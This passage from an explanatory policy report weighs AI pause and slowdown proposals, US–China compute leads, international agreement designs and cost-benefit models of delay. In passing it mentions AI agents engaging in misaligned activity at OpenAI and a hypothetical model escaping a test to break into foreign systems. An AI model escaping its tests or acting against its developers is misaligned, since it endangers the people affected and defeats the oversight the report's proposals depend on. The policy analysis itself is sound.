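The game also assumes that both developers see the same danger. A rival that thinks a catastrophe is impossible expects to get 0 whether both race or both slow down, and to gain 20 by racing alone. Inspectors can catch such a rival cheating on an agreement, but it has no reason to sign one unless somebody persuades it that the danger is real, pays it, or threatens it with something worse.

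### Pauses that end if nobody follows

The blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument about slowing down alone with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which he uses for the view that safety-minded companies must stop, their safety-minded staff must quit and safety-minded countries must heavily restrict AI, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) replied shortly afterwards, on 2 November, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

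Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the good futures will therefore come from everything else, which he calls Plan C. Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out Plan C in steps in his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA*. The safety-minded companies first build as large a lead as they can, since a company that stops today would have no lead to use. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and use the time their lead gives them to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up.

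Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, defends a similar position. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead over its rivals, and some market power, to afford them. If the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent of it.)

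Irving answers that Alexander is attacking the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, the company stops its capability work but resumes training if others don't follow. Staff move to alignment research and products instead of losing their jobs. The company can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than defining one for a whole industry, and can adapt the definition as others join.

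The game supports Irving on the value of making a pause conditional. Suppose the leader pauses for a month and promises to resume if the rival is still racing. A rival that joins the pause gets −5. A rival that refuses gets 0 for one month and −25 for the other eleven, or about −23 on average, so it should join. If the leader instead promises to pause unconditionally, the rival gets 0 by racing and has no reason to join.

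The condition also limits what the leader can lose. If the leader pauses for a month and nobody joins, it loses 1.25 units, while a joint pause gains it 20, so the offer is worth making if the chance that others join is above about 6%. If it pauses for a year and nobody joins, it loses 15, and the chance has to be above 43%. Among American companies, a chance above 6% doesn't seem far-fetched, since OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down.

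Irving accepts that a conditional pause has difficulties that an unconditional one does not. A company that stops for good only has to decide once, but one that stops conditionally must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether others have followed, and then act on that judgement, which companies rarely do. For example, a rival might announce a pause but carry on with small experiments. The company that paused first would have to decide whether that counts, while its investors wanted training to restart and its safety staff wanted the pause to continue. As with any tripwire, it would help to publish in advance the end date, which companies have to join and what evidence will count.

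*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces Alexander's later reply to Vitalik. Alexander again puts a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, but he rejects surrendering if an attempt to strike a bargain fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace counters with an analogy in which the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are planning a coup and that a second militia plans to seize power first to stop them. Pace asks whether the government, after defeating the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it.

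The analogies differ in whether the better side adds to the common danger. Ukraine's army doesn't raise the chance that everyone dies, whereas in the game a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. This difference counts against Alexander's comparison with Ukraine. But avoiding a five-point increase doesn't justify losing the race if losing is as bad as a 20-point increase, so neither analogy settles the matter. Vitalik's broader objection is that every side in a race believes it is the responsible one, so a rule that lets the responsible side race lets everybody race. This is a strong reason to distrust Plan C as a general principle, though a company that really is more careful could accept the objection and still be right about its own case.

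Mowshowitz considers the low odds of a global pause to be Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that reasonable calls to stop do much harm if the pause never comes. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear. That is true of Irving's proposal, because Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for a race that continues anyway, and a pause with an end date includes such a plan. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a lead a short pause uses up and whether the company would resume.

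### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought article, Parrack (2026) concludes that the United States' lead over China is probably large enough to let it slow its frontier research while it continues to deploy AI. The US is only a few months ahead in research, but it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years.

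A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes it about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5, which fits Gan's assumption about caps). The American company could use some of that speed for safety and still keep up. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker.

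Parrack calls nine to one "something of a floor". Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. This calculation treats the United States as a single developer. If five American companies each matched the Chinese half unit, together they would have 6.5 units left, which is still a huge advantage of 13 to one.

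Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace might not slow a company down overall. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A slower company might have avoided some of this. But OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, while a 15% compute cap might delay progress by nine months or a year, so having fewer accidents would make up for only a small part of the delay.

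Parrack raises three objections to the compute argument. China might pool its compute when the United States can't. Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. And the United States might lose its lead by accident and fall behind China.

The cap from the earlier examples allows a rough test of all three. Suppose American companies may use 15% of their compute for capability research while Chinese developers use 64%, and the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute. Suppose also that the American lead is eight months of progress at the Chinese pace, and that compute on each side stays fixed. For the case where China pools its compute, suppose the American side consists of five equal companies.

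| What China does | American company's compute, relative to its rival's | Its pace under the cap, relative to its rival's | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its companies separate | 3.5 times | 91% | 7 years |
| Pools its compute | 1.8 times | 65% | 23 months |
| Triples its compute | 1.2 times | 52% | 17 months |
| Pools and triples it | 0.6 times | 38% | 13 months |

In the first row, Parrack is right. The cap makes the American company slightly slower than its rival, but its lead shrinks too slowly to matter much. Chinese pooling has a much larger effect. The United States could respond by relaxing the cap, since its companies would match the pooled Chinese project at about 36%. Or it could pool too, which would restore the nine-to-one advantage but put American AI into a single project, with the dangers of concentrated power that worry Carlsmith.

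Losing the lead by accident would be less serious under a cap than under a full stop, because companies would still have the chips and the government could let them move those chips back to capability research. But the government would have to notice in time that the lead was shrinking, which requires good intelligence on the pace of Chinese research. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate its pace.

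China's shortage of chips supports Parrack's case. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The comparison doesn't give the ratio of the two countries' total computing capacity, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. But it suggests that China is limited by chips, which makes export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment the most important support for an American slowdown. If the controls failed and China tripled its computing capacity, the time it needs to catch up would fall from seven years to less than a year and a half.

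Those controls may also make a mutual deal harder. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. In the game, such a threat makes racing less attractive even to a rival that sees no danger in AI. But the threat works only if China believes the United States will lift the restrictions once China agrees, so controls that the United States would keep either way give China no reason to sign.

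Theft could make the calculation irrelevant. China could steal a model's weights, copy algorithmic secrets, or use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Parrack thinks any of these could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Until they do, the eight months in the example are not assured.

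Slowing down alone helps the leader when a rival advances mainly by copying, because it slows both of them, whereas racing only gives the rival better models to copy. The danger is that a rival steals the best American model and then improves it with its own compute. A pooled Chinese project that did this would immediately match the capped American company and then advance about one and a half times as fast. Security therefore has to improve before a strict cap starts, or at least alongside it. Parrack counts the time to improve security as one of pacing's main benefits.

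Capping the pace of AI development puts a country's lead at much less risk than stopping completely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. So the United States could probably slow down for a year or two without losing its lead, unless China gets many more chips or steals the leading models. Whether that is long enough depends on how hard alignment is. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a worldwide pause might give safety researchers one or two more years, or longer. Lifland wants a slowdown far longer than the American lead would allow.

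### Three designs for an international agreement

The AI Futures Project, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and William MacAskill have each proposed a way for countries to slow AI development together. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025, and MacAskill proposed his convention in February 2026.

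| | AI Futures Project | MIRI | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None: the United States pauses as soon as possible, then negotiates | None: limits start when the United States and China agree | Experts decide that an intelligence explosion is beginning |
| Limit | A slowdown that the two countries negotiate | No training above $10^{24}$ operations, and restrictions on some research | A one-month pause in frontier development |
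| Verification | Depends on the deal | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Countries must pause verifiably to take part |
| Exit | High confidence in a safe way to build dangerous AI, or failed talks | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | After a month, unless the convention extends it |

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, based on either the AI Futures Project's own "Plan A" or MIRI's agreement, which the group calls "Plan S". (Alexander uses "Plan A" more loosely, for any plan that aims at a global pause.) If talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead, while trying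 to slow China down. This is Irving's conditional pause on the scale of a country, and it has the same weakness, which is that somebody in Washington would have to decide that the talks had failed.

Amodei opposes a pause by the United States alone. He calls the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but says "we should try". A year-long pause would be a mistake at those odds, based on the game's figures, but a month-long pause might still be worth offering.

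MIRI's draft is the strictest and the most detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition, initially as the only members of its executive council. Using more than $10^{24}$ operations to train a model would be illegal. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing to train as the upper limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models.

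A limit on computing would not be enough, because algorithms improve. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations 15 months from now would achieve what takes ten times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or help someone evade the checks. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, since inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

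The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small firms as well as the big AI companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse. They also admit that the political will doesn't yet exist, and propose introducing the agreement in stages.

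Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

MacAskill proposes a convention that would require much less. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once a threshold was crossed. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, using benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Any country that verifiably paused too, and didn't use the time to steal model weights, could send delegates to the convention to draft treaties on limits to AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital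 minds. The United States would probably still have the final say.

A month's pause is short enough for a leader to risk, and a place in the negotiations gives others a reason to pause too. The threshold would also turn a gradual process into a definite event, which politicians find easier to act on. But a month is hardly enough time to negotiate one treaty, let alone several. MacAskill answers that negotiators could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with new constitutions. That helps only if they start well before the experts declare that the threshold has been crossed. In a very fast explosion, the delegates might still meet too late. The experts could also easily disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, since even METR's careful study of one company left a wide range.

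The designs would work best together. A convention with no agreement ready to sign would probably produce only a statement of good intentions, and governments would need an occasion such as a convention to adopt MIRI's text or a milder version. A country could commit now to the one-month pause, which would require almost nothing of it until the alarm goes off, and use the time before then to negotiate limits and develop ways to check them.

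### What governments have agreed to

No government has yet accepted an international limit on the pace of AI research. Recent statements have mostly covered testing, audits and incident reports.

| Statement | Who is behind it | What it contains | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | President Trump and six AI companies | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | Nothing legally |
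| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | More than 20 national leaders | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a UN-backed institution | Nothing: it calls for rules |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | A promise to set the framework up |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | The UK government | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Nothing until countries agree to it |

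Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the meeting and that the White House is considering giving the commitments legal force.

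The audits could still help, because a company that already admits independent auditors could later prove to its rivals that it was keeping to a limit. But unless the law requires the audits, the company can stop admitting auditors as soon as they find something embarrassing.

A week earlier, other leaders had asked for more at the United Nations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes an appeal by more than 20 leaders, with Finland and Norway prominent, for compulsory testing and shared incident reports. Trump used the occasion to promote "Super Intelligence", according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The appeal would matter far more if the United States supported it, because most of the leading developers are there.

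The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026, cites the September appeal and goes a little further. It calls for immediate results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and commits its supporters to common technical standards for evaluating frontier models. Any agreement based on risk would require comparing developers in different countries. Shared standards would make that easier, but they wouldn't stop a developer that did badly.

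The UK plans to promote the Manchester Compact during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the idea on 30 November, calling on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better forum than a meeting of allies. But the timetable looks slow compared with Kokotajlo's median forecast of full automation of research in May 2027.

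Thorbecke reported in September that Washington and Beijing had agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break. She wants the talks kept apart from trade disputes so that neither side can use existential risks as bargaining chips. Salib, by contrast, would use trade to win a deal. Thorbecke's approach suits an exchange of information, which benefits both sides even if they trust each other very little. Salib's approach suits a limit on the pace of research, which China may otherwise have little reason to accept. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit on 25 September by extending their trade truce for two months. An AI agreement that relied on this truce might have to last for years, well beyond the two-month extension.

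A hotline for AI incidents is a more modest aim. If a model escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that this kind of cooperation is the realistic goal, since the United States can benefit from it without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. A hotline would make accidents during a race less dangerous, but it wouldn't slow the race or oblige either country to let others verify its claims.

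## Comparing the costs and benefits of the measures

A hotline costs almost nothing, but a compute cap, a waiting period or a pause makes everybody wait for whatever good advanced AI would do. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how long it is worth waiting, and their answers range from not at all to many years. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

### What a year's delay costs, and what it buys

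The greatest harm from delaying advanced AI is probably medical. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Advanced AI might find treatments for much of what kills them. A year's delay also postpones a year of extra economic growth and might scare off investors who fund AI research. It reduces a country's lead over its rivals, although America's large advantage in compute gives it some room to delay. Enforcing the delay gives officials or inspectors powers that they could abuse.

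In return, safety researchers get a year to learn how to align and test models. Defenders get a year to repair software and build stockpiles, and regulators and courts get a year to catch up.

These benefits depend entirely on what people do with the year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares several kinds of pause in a model that takes its risk figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start reduces this to 40% if safety research carries on with its usual 5% of compute. Putting other uses of the same 12 months into Gan's equations gives very different results:

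| Use of the 12 months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything about safety | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the 50% that capability research was using | 15% |

The first figure is slightly worse than no pause because the existing models remain dangerous for another year. The second is better than one might expect because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff can learn by studying models already in use. All four figures depend on the 75% and the 40%, which are guesses. But a law that stops capability research without specifying how the idle chips should be used could easily produce the result in the second row instead of the fourth.

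Companies currently devote little of their compute to safety. According to Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years.

### A break-even in lives

About 60 million people die each year out of 8 billion. Suppose that faster AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay then saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

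$$\frac{6\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.075\ \text{percentage points}.$$

If AI would prevent all 60 million deaths, the break-even is 0.75 points.

Whether a year of work can achieve that depends on the initial risk. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the work has to remove less than 1% of that risk in the first case and 7.5% in the second. If the risk is 2%, the work has to remove about 4% of it in the first case and 38% in the second. If the risk is 0.5%, the work has to remove 15% of it in the first case. In the second case, no delay could be worthwhile, because even removing the whole risk would save too few lives.

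Other ways of counting make the break-even much higher or much lower. The table gives the percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even.

| Change to the calculation | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Count years of life instead of lives | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Add the loss of a tenth of a year's income | 0.12 | 0.79 |
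| Count 100 billion future people | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 0.75 | 7.5 |

Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the break-even because most people who die in a given year are old. Under the table's assumptions, they would have lived 15 more years on average, compared with 40 for the whole population. But if AI would let everybody live for centuries, someone who dies of cancer the year before that becomes possible loses those centuries too, and the break-even is the same as when counting lives.

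The income row assumes that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, a common estimate for the United States. Losing 40 years of life is then as bad as losing 240 years' consumption, so losing a tenth of a year's income adds only 0.04 points. The deaths matter more than the lost growth unless AI would make people many times richer within a few years.

Counting future people changes the comparison most. At today's birth rate, 100 billion more people will be born in about 750 years. Extinction would prevent all those lives, whereas a year's delay would harm future people very little, since nearly all of them would be born after the treatments arrived. Someone who gives future people as much weight as people alive today should therefore accept a year's delay for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

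Discounting can remove most of the weight that future generations add to the loss from extinction. A discount rate gives harms and benefits less weight the further in the future they occur. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. If the population stays at 8 billion, counting all future generations adds only about 40% to the loss from extinction at that rate, but makes the loss about 25 times as large at 0.1% a year. People who reject discounting on principle still need something like the lower rate, because humanity might die out for some other reason before those future people are born.

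Preventing smaller disasters can also justify a delay, but only if the delay makes them much less likely. For example, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points and the chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten by 0.5 percentage points saves as many lives on average as cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting deaths doesn't measure the harm of a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so someone has to judge how bad that would be.

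The same method applies to the dangers of restraint. If enforcing a delay had a 0.1% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship about as bad as extinction, the expected loss would be equivalent to 8 million lives, more than the 6 million lost to late treatments. People who disagree about delay may therefore disagree more about this small probability than about the harm from late treatments.

### Bostrom on when to launch

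Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above

$$1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

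The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most supporters of delay are offering. The same reasoning would also favor a machine that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree to switch it on, so average life expectancy must leave out something people care about.

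Bostrom's timing model is more useful. In it, the chance of catastrophe falls each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. When the starting risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. Otherwise the best delay is typically a few years, and less than ten. The delay is longest when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because very fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves nothing, it is best never to launch.

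Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. That rate matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but it would mean 200 million deaths next year. The real number is about 60 million, because most people alive now are not yet old. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait is about eight months. With the current rate of 0.75%, it is about 11 years. That is too long, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the best wait is still clearly longer than Bostrom suggests.

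Discounting the future and being cautious about risking one's life also lengthen the wait. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait.

In a more detailed version, safety researchers make slow progress until a superintelligent system exists, then learn quickly for weeks or months because they can study that system directly. This favours moving fast at first and pausing just before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause usually lasts months or a few years. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch once the test results are good enough, rather than on a set date, much like the gates in staged deployment.

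The plan assumes that a company can finish the system and then hold it safely before deploying it. The company would have to keep the system secure, resist using it to build a better one, and stop rivals from catching up. If most of the danger arises while companies use models internally, finishing early means spending longer with the most dangerous system while knowing the least about it. Bostrom recognises part of this problem and warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

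The conclusion also depends on leaving out future generations. The online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that determining the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Still, the paper identifies a harm that supporters of delay often overlook. Delay falls hardest on people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a later one.

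### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), his simplest example has AI raising incomes by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep the income it has reached. Using AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

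$$g > \delta\,v(c),$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for people who consume $c$. At the start $v$ is about 6, so 10% growth outweighs a 1% risk. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them compared with another rise in income. They should stop when $v$ reaches 10.

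The stopping date depends heavily on how fast extra income is assumed to lose its value as people get richer. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled, society should use AI for 40 years and then stop. It would end up about 55 times as rich, but would run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and an extinction risk of about 4%.

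Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI prevents deaths as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way that extra income does. This is why so much risk is acceptable in Bostrom's model, where nearly all the benefit is longer life. But the risk per year in Jones's example never falls, so a pause could not make AI safer. The example can therefore help in deciding how much risk to accept in return for growth, but not when to wait for safety research.

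In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that spending can reduce the danger and starts from how much Americans pay to avoid ordinary risks of death, which implies a value of roughly $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP each year. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be worthwhile even without counting future generations.

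Jones's result depends on the assumption that spending more on safety research reduces the risk. It would not be worth spending 5% of GDP on research that reduced the risk by only a thousandth. The result is still a strong argument for spending far more than companies do now, because nobody can find out how productive the research is without trying it on a larger scale. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research.

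### Learning and racing

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast businesses should adopt a technology that could cause a disaster. They assume that society doesn't know how dangerous the technology is but learns over time, and that if a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. They conclude that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting where the damage would be smallest, and then speed up if nothing goes wrong.

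Surprisingly, they find that a more productive technology can warrant slower adoption if the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gain. This might happen if the same ability can be used to design both medicines and poisons. The larger stakes then make it more valuable to learn about the risks before adopting the technology widely.

The answer depends mainly on the assumption that people learn by waiting. In a related model, the economist Joshua Gans finds that when people learn from adoption itself, faster adoption is generally better. Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Researchers can study a model's alignment in isolation, but they find out how millions of people misuse it only after release. This is a good argument for choosing staged deployment, which lets a limited number of people use the model, over a blanket delay.

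Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) look at competition instead. In their model, as Gan describes it, each firm in a race, or a planner acting for everyone, chooses once how to divide resources between speed and safety. An invented example shows why a firm and a planner might choose differently. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 40, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If one firm moves some staff to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls by one percentage point, but the firm's chance of winning falls by three points. The firm gains 1 from the lower risk and loses 1.2 from the lower chance of winning, so it doesn't move them. A planner would, because the rival gains the 1.2 that the first firm loses, and the lower risk benefits both firms and everyone else.

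The answer depends on assuming that more safety means less speed and that firms choose only once. Firms that choose only once can't adjust after learning that the danger is larger than expected, or slow down on condition that a rival does too. The answer therefore supports limits that apply to all competitors, but it can't be used to determine how strict those limits should be or when they should change.

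### Safety without delay

Gan considers a third source of resources for safety, which is the computing power that serves customers. In the main scenario, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and total compute doubles every six months. The chance of catastrophe in a given month, provided that none has happened yet, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

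Here $F$ is how capable the best model is and $\dot F$ is the pace of progress. $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each further step up in capability. The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. Slower progress adds months of exposure to $h(F)$ and doesn't change $k(F)$, so it helps only if $S$ grows enough in the meantime.

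Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months of fastest progress, or about two months' worth. Spreading this evenly raises the share of compute going to safety from 5% to nearly 15% and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating it early cuts the chance to 51%. On that schedule, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share falls back to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the early schedule cuts it to 14%. Neither schedule delays new capabilities, so the measure delays no cures.

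Early work has two advantages. Whatever researchers learn protects against every later, more dangerous model, and customers lose less because the company has less compute and weaker models at that stage.

When customers give up this much, slowing capability research as well barely reduces the risk further. It helps more when customers have already given up a lot. If they lose six times as much, safety research that draws only on what customers give up reduces the risk to 30%. Slowing capability research as well reduces it to 21%, with less than three months' delay.

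These comparisons all depend on how productive safety research is. Gan chooses a value at which a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, but nobody has measured the real one. Gan also considers a government that promises both to limit monthly risk and to cause no more than a year's delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months, even with all of the company's compute. The government cannot keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

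The most cautious plan in that paper first puts all compute into safety research and then repeats the original path of development. After a year's wait, compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do the capability research that used to need half, and the rest goes to safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises, the risk falls to 8%. Customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The plan also relies on knowledge about weak models remaining useful for strong ones. If alignment methods stop working at each new level, early research reduces the risk much less, and a series of shorter pauses would be better than one long pause at the start.

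### The measures compared

The estimates of time gained from caps, waiting periods and delayed training come from the AI Futures Project's simulations. The table converts delays into lives by assuming that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths.

| Measure | Time bought | Cost if the danger is unreal | Need for a warning | Reversibility | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire with a prepared brake | None until it goes off | Preparation and false alarms | High | High | Low, if an outsider sets the threshold |
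| 15% compute cap | About a year | Up to 6 million lives | None | Medium: raise it in steps | Medium: officials classify research |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 2 to 5 months | Up to 2.5 million lives | None | High | Medium: an agency can extend it |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Up to 50,000 lives | None | High | Low |
| Full pause for a year | About a year | Up to 6 million lives, and perhaps the investment boom | None | Low: a sudden restart is risky | High, if it is worldwide |
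| Staged deployment | Varies with the test results | Later products, and a wider gap between insiders and the public | Low: each gate is a fresh test | High until others copy the model | Medium: developers choose who gets access |
| More compute for safety, early | None | About two months of customers' services | None | High | Low |
| Verified compute disclosure | None by itself | Auditing, and some loss of privacy | None | High, apart from devices built into chips | Medium: records of customers' requests |
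| Insurance and liability | None | Premiums | None | High | Low |
| Stockpiles and software repairs | None | Low: they also help against ordinary threats | None | Medium: the money is spent | Low |
| International limit | A month to decades | Up to 6 million lives for each year | Depends on the agreement | Low | High |

In the figures for lives, every delay in AI capability counts as an equal delay in medicine, which is probably too pessimistic for a cap. Hospitals and drug companies could run existing models on the chips that a cap frees up, and IFP suggests moving staff and compute towards applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. If this recovered half of the lost treatments, the break-even for a year's delay would fall below 0.04 percentage points.

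Weak measures also need only reduce risk slightly to be worthwhile. The six-week delay to a training run is justified if it cuts the chance of extinction by one in 200,000. Better security for the new model could plausibly achieve that.

The cheapest measures in the table are stockpiles, software repairs and an early shift of compute to safety. They are worth having almost regardless of how likely an intelligence explosion is. But they do not slow research, so they could all fall behind if progress became ten times as fast.

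### Which measures help each other

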